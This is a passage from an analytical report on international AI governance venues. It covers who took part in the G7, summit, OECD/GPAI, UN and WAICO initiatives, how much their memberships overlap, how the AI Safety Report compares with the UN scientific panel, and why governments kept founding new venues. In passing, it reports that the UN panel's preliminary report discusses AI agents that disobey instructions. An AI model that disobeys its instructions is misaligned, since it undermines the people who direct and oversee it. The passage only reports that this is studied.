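| 2 | 23 | 46 |
| 1 | 21 | 21 |
| 0 | 118 | 0 |
| **Total** | **193** | **211** |

The 193 countries had a total of 211 participations, a mean of about 1.1 each. The mean is a poor guide to a typical country, because the 21 countries in four or more initiatives accounted for 114 of the 211, or 54 per cent.

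Only the G7 members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) were in all seven texts. No other country could have been, because one of the texts was a G7 statement. If the advisory body had left that statement out, nine countries would have been in all six of the others. Even then, 118 countries would still have been in none, because every G7 member had joined at least one other text.

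The absent countries were mostly in the Global South. They included 48 of the 54 African states, 44 of the 54 in the UN's Asia-Pacific group and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Only one of the 23 Eastern European states was missing, and none of the 29 in the group that covers Western Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand.

Much of Europe's high score comes from the treaty. All 46 members of the Council of Europe took part in drafting it, and they make up three fifths of the 75 countries that joined at least one initiative. The 75 therefore include San Marino but not Bangladesh or Ethiopia, which have far larger populations.

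Some of the 118 countries have substantial AI activity. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI noted in a slide presentation that nine of them were among the top 60 AI nations.

### What the count leaves out

The advisory body deliberately excluded UNESCO's Recommendation and the General Assembly's two 2024 resolutions. Almost every government had accepted these three texts on AI, so a country in none of the seven initiatives may still have endorsed all three.

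It also did not count a country as taking part in an initiative that only the EU or the African Union had joined. This lowers the number of initiatives credited to EU members, but none of them is among the 118, because all 27 belong to the Council of Europe. African governments had no similar membership to keep them out of the 118.

The count also does not measure influence. A government that signed the finished Bletchley Declaration scores one point, the same as a government that spent two years negotiating the treaty. The Bletchley and Seoul summits count separately, although Britain and South Korea invited nearly the same countries to both.

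The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI accepted that small groups make sense early on, when governments are still experimenting and disagree about norms, but thought their drawbacks would grow later. Any future ban on a use of AI, for instance, would be enforceable only with worldwide support. The body also linked the absence of so many countries to gaps in the major initiatives' agendas, such as access to computing power, the governance of training data and the use of AI in armed conflict.

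The Oxford Martin plan for the summits was based on a different view, that rules for the most capable models mainly need the few countries with authority over the companies that build them. The two positions are partly compatible, since an agreement on testing frontier models needs fewer governments than one on who gets access to them, but the 118 countries had no say in either.

Several of the clubs let non-members support their initiatives, such as the OECD Principles and the Hiroshima Process. The advisory body doubted that this would widen representation quickly enough.

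### How much do the venues' members overlap?

The Jaccard index measures how much the memberships of two venues overlap. It is the number of members they share divided by the number of distinct members across both, and it ranges from 0 for no shared members to 1 for identical lists.

Canada, France, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU belong to both the G7, where the EU is an eighth participant, and the ten-member network of AI safety institutes. Germany and Italy are only in the G7, and Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea are only in the network. The two venues therefore share six of their twelve combined members, an overlap of 0.5.

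The table makes the same calculation for the summits. It uses the lists published by the UK government for Bletchley, the Australian government for Seoul and India's Ministry of External Affairs for New Delhi. For Paris, it uses the list in *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), published by the French president's office (the Élysée). The EU and any other organisation that signed each count as one member.

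| Pair | Shared members | Distinct members | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley and Seoul (ministers) | 26 | 31 | 0.84 |
| Institutes' network and Seoul (leaders) | 9 | 12 | 0.75 |
| Paris and New Delhi | 52 | 100 | 0.52 |
| Institutes' network and G7 with the EU | 6 | 12 | 0.50 |
| Bletchley and Paris | 23 | 66 | 0.35 |
| Institutes' network and Bletchley | 10 | 29 | 0.34 |
| Bletchley and New Delhi | 27 | 94 | 0.29 |
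| Institutes' network and New Delhi | 10 | 92 | 0.11 |

Bletchley and Seoul were almost the same gathering. Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the first text but not the second, and Mexico and New Zealand the second but not the first. (New Zealand added its name to the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, which would raise the overlap to 0.87.)

Two lists can have a low score even when one contains everyone on the other, if their lengths differ greatly. All ten members of the institutes' network endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but the score is only 0.34 because 19 others also signed. All ten are also among the New Delhi endorsers, but that list is longer still, so the score drops to 0.11. The Paris list does not include all ten because Britain and the United States refused to sign.

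The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes all came from the Bletchley group, so the network brought no new country into international work on AI. They made up about a third of that group and agreed to cooperate more closely. All of them except Kenya had also signed the Seoul Declaration.

Only 18 countries and the EU endorsed all four of the broad summit texts, from Bletchley, the Seoul ministers' meeting, Paris and New Delhi. The 18 include India, Indonesia, Kenya, Rwanda and much of Western Europe. The United States and Britain did not endorse the Paris text, and China did not endorse the Seoul one. Most of the countries that endorsed all four are therefore not home to the leading AI companies.

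Ninety-eight countries endorsed at least one of the four summit texts. They are 97 of the UN's 193 members and the Vatican, which is not a member. The other 96 UN members have endorsed none of the texts.

New Delhi included the most countries from the 118 that had been in none of the advisory body's seven initiatives. Twelve African countries endorsed its declaration. Only six African countries had been in any of the seven initiatives, and two of those, Nigeria and South Africa, did not endorse it, so at least eight of the twelve were among the 118. The same reasoning gives at least 14 in the Asia-Pacific group and at least seven in Latin America and the Caribbean, for a total of at least 29 of the 90 countries on the New Delhi list. Bletchley and Seoul had none, because their texts were among the seven initiatives used to identify the 118.

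### Entry rules and priorities

The fifteen-instrument survey by Guey and colleagues was mainly an attempt to see whether the rule for joining a venue goes with what the venue is for. They scored each founding text on how much it emphasised different themes, with 0, 0.5 or 1 for each, and combined five of the scores into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

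The index can run from −2, for a text concerned only with rights and safety, to +3.

| Who may join | Instruments and their scores |
|---|---|
| Any state | WAICO +2; China's 2023 initiative +1.5; UNESCO's Recommendation +1; the UN panel and Dialogue 0 |
| States that share certain values | GPAI −1; institutes' network −1; Hiroshima Process −1.5; Council of Europe convention −1.5 |
| States with certain capabilities | OECD Principles −1 |
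| Members of a region | African Union strategy +1.5; Southeast Asian guide 0; EU AI Act −2 |
| Members of another club | BRICS statement +2; Seoul summit −0.5; Bletchley summit −1 |

Every venue with a values test scores below zero, and no venue open to all states does. None of the eight Western-led instruments made development its main concern. Guey and colleagues found that only WAICO and the Chinese initiative that preceded it combined open entry with a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development. They concluded that a "second pole" is forming in AI governance, and that WAICO would be the first standing organisation built around it.

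The contrast between the clubs that select members by their values and the Chinese proposals is convincing, since the founding texts state it openly. The claim that China found an empty space is weaker, because it depends on how the index works. Three themes raise a score and only two lower it, so a text that gave full weight to all five would score +1. UNESCO's text scores +1, only half a point below China's 2023 initiative, so one slightly different judgment about it could have made it a third case in that space.

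The scores for how widely a venue draws its members also depend on judgment. Bletchley, with 28 countries, gets 0.6 on a scale from club to universal, while the African Union's strategy, which covers a whole continent, gets 0.33. Guey and colleagues publish all their scores but say they have not formally tested whether other researchers would assign the same ones.

Guey and colleagues picked the fifteen cases by hand to represent each political bloc, which makes a contrast between blocs easier to find. The ITU, for example, is not among the fifteen, though it is open to all states and works to close the digital divide. The researchers respond that it is a technical agency within the UN and does not make general rules for AI.

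The other main limit is timing. WAICO was scored in June 2026 from China's description of its plans, a month before the first countries signed its founding agreement, whereas most of the other cases had finished texts. It got one point out of five for its organisation, based on whether it had a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The agreement gives it at least a charter, a secretariat on paper and a list of founding members.

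Guey and colleagues also predicted that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries that were absent from Western-led bodies, and the signatures allow a first check. The first 29 signatories included ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). None belonged to the G7. By the end of July, 13 African countries had signed, at least seven of which must be among the 118. But Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya had all been at Bletchley, so not every signatory was an outsider.

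The second prediction was that WAICO would have no political test for entry, and the agreement does let any state apply. The third was that WAICO would share few members with GPAI. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both. If they are the only three, WAICO's 37 signatories in July and GPAI's 46 countries make 80 distinct countries, and the overlap is 3 out of 80, or about 0.04.

All three predictions have held so far, though none was very likely to fail. China had already promised open entry, and press reports had described the regions of the countries it invited. If members of both WAICO and GPAI started to leave one of them, that would be more informative, but there is no sign of that yet.

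### Did the UN close the gap?

Secretary-General Guterres told the Shanghai conference in July 2026 that "every nation needs a seat at the table", Xinhua reported. Every nation can now attend and speak at the Global Dialogue, and the 118 have the same right to do so as the G7. On this narrow measure, the UN has closed the gap. The scientific panel's 40 experts, however, do not represent their governments.

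Most of the 118 countries also sent delegations to the Geneva meeting. Delegations from 163 countries attended. If all of these countries were UN members, 30 of the 193 members were absent, so at least 88 of the 118 attended.

Counting attendance gives a higher figure for participation than counting endorsements or signatures. About 118 countries took part in the New Delhi summit, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). These are not the same 118 countries as in the UN's count. Ninety had endorsed the summit's declaration when the Indian foreign ministry compiled its list. The Shanghai conference drew officials from 102 countries and international organisations, and 29 of the countries signed the WAICO agreement, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

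At the Paris summit, fewer countries took part in the more demanding work. Fifty-eight countries signed the statement, but at least half of them had no part in the preparatory working group on governance that Singh and Verdier chaired, which had only 29 member states. According to the Élysée, nine countries founded the platform for public interest AI: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. Five of the nine are developing or middle-income countries outside Europe.

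For this kind of work, a government needs officials who can read the drafts, consult colleagues at home and return to the next meeting with a position. According to the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, one reason this is hard even within the UN is that each agency deals with a different part of a national government. UNESCO's contacts are in ministries of education, science and culture, the ITU's are in telecommunications, and the International Labour Organization's are in labour ministries. A country may therefore have a seat in all three agencies without any official who follows AI across them.

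Kenya shows how membership can differ from capacity. It belongs to the institutes' network and the Hiroshima Friends Group, endorsed all four broad summit texts, and signed the WAICO agreement. It has more formal ties than many European countries, but it joined the network without a safety institute. It still wrote fraud tasks for the third joint test, which suggests that a small team can contribute when the job is specific.

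Few direct measures of effective participation exist. When the General Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, 72 of the 193 countries did not vote. Some may have lacked an available diplomat or instructions from home, but others may have stayed away to avoid taking sides against the United States, so the figure does not show how many countries lacked the capacity to take part.

Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger*, criticised the resolution behind the two UN bodies for recognising gaps in countries' capacity but leaving the solutions to later discussions. The criticism is fair, since neither body received a new budget, and donations for officials' travel do not pay for them to work on AI during the rest of the year.

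Small states can partly make up for this by sharing negotiators, as the G77 and China did in the talks on the panel and the Dialogue. But the common position can omit a member's own priorities, as the G77's joint statement in Geneva omitted Uruguay's concern for human rights.

The UN also gives leading roles to small countries that were in none of the seven initiatives the advisory body reviewed. El Salvador co-chaired the first Dialogue, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, with fewer than 50,000 people, will co-chair the second in May 2027. Its ambassador will help run the consultations on what governments can agree about AI, which gives the country far more influence than signing a finished declaration would have.

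## How are the venues connected to one another?

The venues connect in five ways. Governments in one venue can create another body or cite another venue's text, and two venues can share a secretariat, share people, or meet on the same date in the same place. Governments that create a body usually keep some control over it. The other four links mostly help officials keep track of one another's work.

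### Five kinds of link

The Global Digital Compact is the clearest example of a text leading to new bodies, in this case the UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. The General Assembly set up both, so it can change their mandates or close them. The summits have looser ties to the bodies that came out of them. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) calls the Seoul Statement of Intent the network's "founding document", but the leaders who adopted it only expressed an ambition, and it gives them no authority over what the institutes do.

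One venue can easily cite another's text, because a citation need not commit anyone to act on it. The leaders at the Seoul summit, for instance, welcomed the UN General Assembly's first AI resolution without promising to follow its recommendations. Diplomats still argue over citations, because a government can later claim that its partners accepted the cited text.

The OECD is the best example of a shared secretariat, since its staff run both GPAI and the Hiroshima reporting scheme. They also wrote a study of generative AI that ministers used in preparing the Hiroshima principles and code, as the G7 (2023) acknowledged. Staff who serve two venues can carry a definition or a questionnaire from one to the other without negotiation.

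The most prominent person to connect two venues is Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel.

The UN General Assembly scheduled the first Global Dialogue alongside the ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva in July 2026. The WSIS Forum, a yearly UN meeting on the information society, took place there the same week. An official could attend all three on one trip, but the programmes overlapped, so a delegation of one or two people would have had to miss a good deal.

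Organisations that meet in the same city do not necessarily work together. According to Tanner and colleagues, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched an initiative at AI for Good that invites organisations worldwide to pool their resources for testing AI models. That same month, the network of AI safety institutes, which has no Chinese member, met in Seoul to finish its own testing guide.

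### Which texts name which venues?

The table lists the main AI venues and texts that appear in eight founding or early texts. It leaves out general UN resolutions on technology and human rights.

| Text | UN bodies and texts it names | Other venues and texts it names |
|---|---|---|
| G7 leaders' statement, Oct 2023 | None | OECD, GPAI, the Bletchley summit |
| Bletchley Declaration, Nov 2023 | Only the Sustainable Development Goals | Future AI safety summits |
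| G7 ministers' statement, Dec 2023 | The UN, UNESCO | OECD and its AI Principles, GPAI |
| Resolution 78/265, Mar 2024 | AI for Good, UNESCO's Recommendation, the High-level Advisory Body, the planned Compact | None |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | The UN, resolution 78/265, the advisory body, the planned Compact | G7, the Hiroshima code and Friends Group, G20, OECD, GPAI, Council of Europe, the other summits |
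| Resolution 78/311, July 2024 | Resolution 78/265, the advisory body, the planned Compact | None |
| Global Digital Compact (AI chapter), Sept 2024 | UNESCO's Recommendation, the advisory body | None |
| Resolution 79/325, Aug 2025 | The Compact, resolutions 78/265 and 78/311, AI for Good, a UN inter-agency group | None |

The clubs barely mentioned the UN at first. The G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) refers to the British summit two days later but not to the UN. The G7's *Hiroshima Leaders' Communiqué* (2023), from May of that year, cites the UN Charter, but as a basis for the group's work in general. The UK government's copy of the Bletchley Declaration refers to "existing international fora" without naming any.

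In December 2023, G7 ministers planned to promote their vision for advanced AI at the UN and elsewhere. The Seoul Declaration lists the UN first among the initiatives to work with. By the time of the declaration, the General Assembly had adopted an AI resolution that the leaders could welcome.

The UN texts do not cite the other venues in return. In resolution 79/325 the Assembly recalled six of its own resolutions and no text from the G7, the OECD or the AI summits. The Compact was slightly more open. In it, governments recognised international and regional efforts in general and wanted the panel to draw on "existing national, regional and international initiatives and research networks". The Assembly left that phrase out of the resolution a year later. It asked the panel to synthesise existing research and allowed it to consult outside experts informally, so the panel can use work from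 other venues but has no duty to cooperate with them.

The most likely reason the UN General Assembly did not name the Hiroshima code or the Bletchley Declaration in a resolution is that most member governments had no part in writing them. Naming either text would have meant asking those governments to acknowledge a smaller group's work, and any of them could have objected.

One venue can have considerable influence on another's texts without being cited. UN General Assembly Resolution 78/265 does not name the G7's Hiroshima Process, but several of the measures it recommends closely follow the G7's principles from five months earlier. Both texts call for "reliable content authentication and provenance mechanisms", give watermarking as the example, and include the same caveat about technical feasibility. Both also refer to the "capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate" use of AI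 systems. All seven G7 countries were among the first sponsors of the draft resolution.

The General Assembly seems to have adopted, without a vote, some wording that began in the G7. The G7 had addressed it to organisations that develop or use AI, whereas the Assembly addressed it mainly to governments. According to UN News (2024), Ambassador Thomas-Greenfield presented the resolution as a way to amplify the work of the ITU, UNESCO and the Human Rights Council, which was probably a better way to win support than crediting the G7.

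### How GPAI merged with the OECD's work on AI

Governments have often added AI venues but rarely combined them. The main exception is the Global Partnership on AI, whose members merged it with the OECD's AI programme in July 2024.

Until then, the OECD had focused on principles and policy, while GPAI ran practical projects with its own members and expert centres, including one planned in Tokyo.

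Other venues therefore had to work with both the OECD and GPAI on AI. When the G7 announced the Hiroshima working group in May 2023, it promised to cooperate with both, as the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. Both attended the ministers' meeting that December as "knowledge partners". The leaders in Seoul still listed them separately in May 2024, two months before the merger.

The merged partnership kept GPAI's name and the OECD's staff. GPAI had 28 member countries before the merger. The new partnership began with 44, made up of the OECD's 38 members and six others, including India and Brazil. The merger thus added 16 OECD countries that had not belonged to GPAI and gave the six non-OECD members a place in the OECD's work on AI.

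Sources describe the change differently. Velasco and colleagues wrote that the OECD now hosts GPAI, although it had supplied the secretariat from the start. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) says that the OECD had "recently absorbed" it. "Absorbed" is fair, because new members must accept the OECD's principles and work through its secretariat. But countries outside the OECD kept some standing, and India chaired GPAI at the time.

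The merger of GPAI with the OECD's AI programme was unusually easy because the two already shared a secretariat and a set of principles, and 22 of GPAI's 28 countries belonged to the OECD. Members did not have to build a new organisation or persuade rival governments to accept their values. Supporters of the proposal could promise lower costs and less duplication without taking much away from anyone.

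Few other pairs of venues have these advantages. Merging the AI summits with the UN's Global Dialogue would require future summit hosts to give up control of the guest list and programme. To merge WAICO with GPAI, members would have to agree on whether countries must share certain values to join.

The merger also tied GPAI more closely to the OECD's reputation as a club of rich nations. Pouget and colleagues observe that this reputation has sometimes defeated the OECD's attempts to involve more countries. The merger did not create this problem, since GPAI had always selected its members by their values.

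### Two scientific assessments of AI

The clearest duplication is between the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel. Both review existing research so that governments can discuss AI using the same evidence.

The Safety Report came first. The British government commissioned it at Bletchley with the support of the other countries there, initially for one year. Bengio's team presented an interim version in Seoul in May 2024. The first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. The team also published two shorter updates in late 2025.

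The interim report described what general-purpose AI can do and how quickly its abilities are growing. It also assessed how well researchers can test such systems and reduce their risks, and examined particular dangers, from deliberate misuse to effects on society as a whole.

Britain set the rules for producing the interim report and gave Yoshua Bengio full editorial control. Writers from different regions and fields drafted the text. Representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN could comment on it and record their disagreement. The Irish representative recorded a short dissent, calling the report's general tone "excessively negative".

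The report covered only general-purpose AI, so it left out facial recognition and the algorithms that recommend videos, which already affect many people. It also concentrated on risks, although many governments care at least as much about AI's benefits. It used published sources and could not include companies' confidential data. Some of its sources had not gone through peer review, because researchers in this field often publish first.

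The UN panel differs on most of these points.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | From the Bletchley summit, for one year at first | From the General Assembly, with a possible review in September 2027 |
| Who decides on the text | One chair | 40 experts appointed by the Assembly, with two elected co-chairs |
| Governments' part | Comment on drafts through an advisory panel | Give their views in briefings up to twice a year |
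| Subject | Risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of all non-military AI |
| Timing | A version before each summit from Seoul to New Delhi | Every year, for the Global Dialogue |
| Main audience | Governments at the summits | All 193 UN members |

Bengio has much more power over the Safety Report than over the UN panel's work. He co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa and needs the broad agreement of its other members. His double role should help each group know what the other is planning. But a government that distrusts his view of AI risk now has a reason to discount both reports.

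### The Carnegie argument for keeping both

In July 2024, two months before governments agreed to create the UN panel, the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held a workshop on how the two efforts could fit together. The paper by Pouget and colleagues came out of that meeting. It argues that no single body can satisfy all the demands on a scientific assessment of AI:

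- Governments are more likely to accept findings that they helped to write, but their involvement slows the work and can weaken the conclusions.
- A broad report can interest more countries, but it leaves less room for a difficult technical subject such as the risks of the most capable models.
- Peer-reviewed research is more reliable, but it leaves out much of the newest evidence, which companies hold.

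Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed two different reports. The UN would produce one on AI's benefits and risks over a cycle of several years, with governments deeply involved, as they are in the climate panel's reports. Independent scientists would produce the other, on the risks of advanced AI, at least once a year. If only one report were possible, they thought a UN one would probably be the most workable.

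The independent report would need a permanent host, and each of the three candidates had a weakness. The institutes' network had technical knowledge but few members and no Chinese institute. The OECD had long experience of annual reports but would have found it hard to include China as an equal. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific bodies from around the world, was more inclusive but depended on project funding.

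Governments have followed only part of this plan. The Safety Report continued past its first mandate and kept its narrow subject. But the Assembly gave the UN panel an annual deadline and let scientists write the text without government approval. The panel resembles the UN's committee on atomic radiation, whose scientists receive data and comments from governments but do not need their approval. Pouget and colleagues had considered that model but thought it would suit AI less well, because radiation science is fairly stable and AI involves commercial and security interests.

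They warned that a UN report by scientists alone might dilute the discussion of AI risks and still lack the legitimacy of government approval. The warning about legitimacy looks sound, as the United States voted against the panel's appointment and no government has formally accepted its findings. There is less sign of dilution, since the panel's preliminary report covers seven broad areas, from jobs to child safety, but still discusses unreliable safety tests and AI agents that disobey instructions.

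The Assembly's choice also made reporting much faster. The UN panel published its first findings about four months after its first meeting. An AI report produced on the climate panel's schedule would describe systems that hardly anyone still used.

But the two groups resemble each other more than Pouget and colleagues intended, because both now work quickly and without government approval. At the July 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised, experts noted that both reports cover disruption to jobs, biological threats and effects on people's autonomy. Both also identify gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before releasing a system.

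This agreement is weaker than independent confirmation because the two groups review much of the same research and share a leader. It is still useful to diplomats, because a government that had no part in the Safety Report can cite a similar finding from a panel whose members the Assembly appointed.

Pouget and colleagues suggested several ways to coordinate the reports, including a written agreement, joint events and shared experts. Bengio's two posts make him a shared expert. The Assembly neither provided for a written agreement nor mentioned the Safety Report in resolution 79/325. A report can still influence UN work without a formal tie. The Stern Review, a 2006 British government study of the economics of climate change, did so because it was good and relevant.

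A clearer division of labour would probably help both groups. The UN panel could use the Safety Report's technical work on advanced AI and spend more of its limited money on subjects the report leaves out, such as languages and access. It could not rely entirely on the report, because governments that had no say in it might then reject the panel's conclusions too.

The panel will present its next report in New York in May 2027, and the Geneva summit follows in June. If the Safety Report again comes out shortly before the summit, governments could receive two assessments of AI within a few weeks.

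### Who coordinates the venues?

The UN has several arrangements for coordinating its own agencies. In March 2024 the General Assembly asked them to work together on AI through "appropriate inter-agency mechanisms". In resolution 79/325 it named one of these, the Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence, as a source of support for the panel and the Dialogue. The Compact's clauses, reproduced in ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, include governments' request for an office to "facilitate system-wide coordination". The resulting office is the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

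These arrangements can stop two agencies from offering the same training course to the same ministry, but they cannot make an agency give up a project, because each agency keeps its own mandate and budget. They also have no authority over the G7, the summits or the institutes' network.

In January 2025, Velasco and colleagues proposed linking the summits to the UN. Under their plan, the organisers would align their meeting dates, share information and divide the subject, with the summits focusing on advanced AI and the UN on broader digital governance. Velasco and colleagues also wanted similar contact with the institutes' network. The plan would be hard to carry out while the summits have no permanent staff, because the UN would have to start again with a new host government for each summit.

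The Global Dialogue came closest to trying to coordinate the venues. Its Geneva programme included a high-level session for governments called "Dialogue of Dialogues". The UN is a sensible place for such a session, since every government may attend. But the Dialogue cannot adopt rules, so it could not tell the other venues which of them should handle a subject or ask one to stop working on it.

The AI for Good Global Commission held its first meeting in Geneva on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended. The ITU launched it with Rwanda's president and the head of the software company Salesforce. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state, the leaders of UN agencies and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic. It aims to help the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, an issue that several UN bodies already cover.

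One of the experts who met later that month thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, like the conductor of an orchestra, without creating new frameworks. The comparison somewhat overstates the UN's position, because the G7 and the summit hosts have not agreed to follow its lead or to work from a common plan.

In its first AI resolution, the UN General Assembly stressed the need to prevent "the fragmentation of the governance" of AI, but it did not assign anyone to do so. It could have assigned a UN body, but only for the UN's own work. The G7's leaders, the OECD's members and each summit host make their own decisions and do not answer to the Assembly.

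Most of the coordination therefore falls to governments that belong to several venues. Japan can try to keep the Hiroshima code, GPAI's projects and the UN's common understandings consistent because its officials take part in all three. To do this, its diplomats in New York have to know what their colleagues have agreed at the OECD in Paris.

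## Why did governments keep founding new venues?

Governments founded or renewed fourteen venues between 2023 and 2025, even though every new venue gives them more meetings to staff and more texts to keep consistent. Five explanations are plausible and compatible with one another, so the useful test is which venues each can explain.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Explains well | Explains badly | Main evidence |
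|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock of ChatGPT | Many venues soon after its release, in many regions | Hiroshima AI Process | Council of Europe convention | Officials' words |
| Gap in remit | New venues do work that no older body does | Network of AI safety institutes | Paris summit | Officials' words |
| Exclusion from clubs | States left out push for universal bodies | UN Global Dialogue | Network of AI safety institutes | Officials' words |
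| Rivalry | Powers found bodies they can lead | WAICO | Bletchley summit | Mostly inference |
| Low cost | Most venues are voluntary and have few staff | AI summit series | Council of Europe convention | Hosts' words on prestige, inference on cost |

### The shock of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Seven of the fourteen venues began within the next twelve months, including groups in BRICS, the Commonwealth and Latin America. The last of the other seven began in August 2025.

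Officials themselves referred to the sudden progress in AI when they announced new venues. In May 2023 the G7 leaders wrote that they needed to "immediately take stock" of generative AI, and gave this as the reason for the Hiroshima Process. RTÉ reported at the time that governments were under pressure to act quickly. When the UK government announced its summit three weeks later, it referred to the "rapid advancement" of AI.

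Two rough counts suggest that governments paid more attention to AI after ChatGPT's release. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) reports that about 39 speeches in the UN General Assembly's 2023 general debate mentioned AI, compared with two in 2017, though some of that rise may have come before ChatGPT. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape*, a forum post based on a hand-coded list of events, reports that AI regulatory events rose from 0.15 a month, or about two a year, to one a month after the release. This second count covers AI regulation in general, not only international venues.

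The shock of ChatGPT's release does not explain the Council of Europe's convention, which began with a feasibility study in 2019. It probably doesn't explain the first REAIM summit on military AI either. The summit took place less than three months after the release, with more than 2,000 delegates and a text that the Dutch government had negotiated beforehand, so planning must have started earlier.

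The shock of ChatGPT's release does not explain why governments founded so many venues, since they could have responded with a single agency. In spring 2023 three of OpenAI's founders proposed one for superintelligence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and UN Secretary-General Guterres supported the idea. A year later the Carnegie Endowment (2024) predicted that a regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping institutions, would emerge instead.

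Governments also relied to a large extent on organisations they already had. Natorski lists 17 AI frameworks, some of them older than ChatGPT, and places 11 in organisations or forums that already existed when they took up AI. The G7 had been discussing AI since 2016.

### A gap in what existing bodies covered

The UK government explained why it was holding the Bletchley summit in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants that names two main concerns: misuse of advanced AI, for example in biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over it. The government thought that existing international processes and national policies could best deal with misinformation, bias and mass automation, and it wanted the summit to be "complementary and not duplicative".

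The Bletchley summit filled a gap in membership as much as in subject. The G7's Hiroshima Process already dealt with advanced AI, and the G7 published its code of conduct two days before the summit, but it could not offer a meeting that included China.

The network of AI safety institutes is a better example. The first institute was founded only in November 2023, so no older body could have linked the institutes or run their joint tests.

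Governments fill a gap with a new venue only if they cannot, or will not, give the work to an existing one. GPAI was an obvious candidate for work on advanced AI because it already had expert groups and projects. But according to Natorski, France and Canada dominated its structure, its budget was uncertain and its mandate was unclear. These weaknesses may help explain why Britain started a new venue, though British officials did not give them as a reason.

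By the time of the Paris summit, gaps in what existing bodies covered no longer explained why governments founded new venues. France gave the future of work its own track, although GPAI had run an expert group on that subject since 2020. The programme also included culture, which is part of UNESCO's remit.

### Exclusion from the clubs

A week before the Bletchley summit, the Institute for Government (2023), a British think tank, noted that the event had drawn criticism for its "narrow cast list". Governments that were not invited to such meetings had seats at the UN and asked to take part there. In a 2023 statement quoted by Natorski, the G77 and China told negotiators that the process leading to the Global Digital Compact must ensure "full and equal participation of all States, especially developing countries". The Global Dialogue gave them that participation in talks on AI.

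Support for a larger UN role extended beyond the excluded states. Natorski found that the Secretary-General and UN agencies were very active in setting the agenda. They had an obvious interest in doing so. The United States led the first General Assembly resolution on AI even though it belonged to every major club.

Russia, Iran, Belarus and North Korea, none of which took part in the Bletchley summit, have repeatedly opposed AI-related resolutions in the UN General Assembly.

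Exclusion has nothing to say about the institutes' network, whose members had all been at Bletchley.

### Rivalry and competitive regime creation

Powerful states may prefer a body they can lead to one where others set the terms. Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, use the term "competitive regime creation" for one version of this, in which a coalition dissatisfied with an existing institution founds a new one to challenge the old one's rules, practices or mission. They use "regime shifting" for cases where the coalition turns to another existing institution instead.

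In their account, the coalition first finds that it cannot change the existing institution from within. It then needs a realistic alternative, which is easier to find if the coalition includes powerful states. An institution facing such a threat would normally adapt to avoid losing authority, but it may not if its members think the coalition is bluffing or if someone with enough power blocks the change. In global health, for example, donors challenged the World Health Organization's dominance by creating Gavi and other specialised bodies.

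Guey and colleagues apply the concept to WAICO, and much of it fits. China is not a member of GPAI, it had objected to "exclusive groups" in 2023, and its AI industry made an alternative venue credible.

Morse and Keohane also require the new body's rules or practices to conflict with the old one's or modify them significantly, which is a harder condition to meet. WAICO has a different rule for admitting members, but it has not adopted any rule on AI that a GPAI member would have to break, and some countries belong to both.

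Guey and colleagues prefer a milder reading, in which WAICO fits best as a place where developing countries agree on a position before taking it to larger forums. They call this "a caucus with an address". Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, similarly expects China to build agreement in WAICO and then use it to coordinate positions at the UN, which China's 2025 action plan calls the "main channel" for AI governance. On this reading, WAICO competes with the Western clubs but not with the UN. China is also active inside the UN. In May 2026, its vice minister of science and technology promoted China's part in UN-led AI frameworks, according to Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*.

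The evidence for China's motive is mostly indirect. Chinese officials say they founded WAICO to help the Global South, not to weaken anyone else's institution. The timing of the proposal shows little about why China acted, although some commentators have treated it as significant. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action* points out that China published its action plan and proposed WAICO three days after the Trump administration released its own plan in July 2025. But China made its announcement at an annual conference, and three days is too short a time to design an international organisation.

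Rivalry doesn't explain the Bletchley summit well, because the UK invited China, a rival. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Rishi Sunak (2023) argued that any serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

Rivalry also does not easily explain the General Assembly's two AI resolutions of 2024. China sponsored the American text and the United States supported the Chinese one, though rivals might be expected to obstruct each other. This contradicts the looser claim that rivalry drives everything, but not Morse and Keohane's concept, which covers conflict between institutions rather than disagreement inside one.

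The competition reappeared afterwards. The United States and Morocco formed a "group of friends" of about 70 countries around the American resolution, while China and Zambia formed another, of about 80 countries, around the Chinese resolution. Natorski sees the two groups tending to divide between North and South.

### Low cost and prestige

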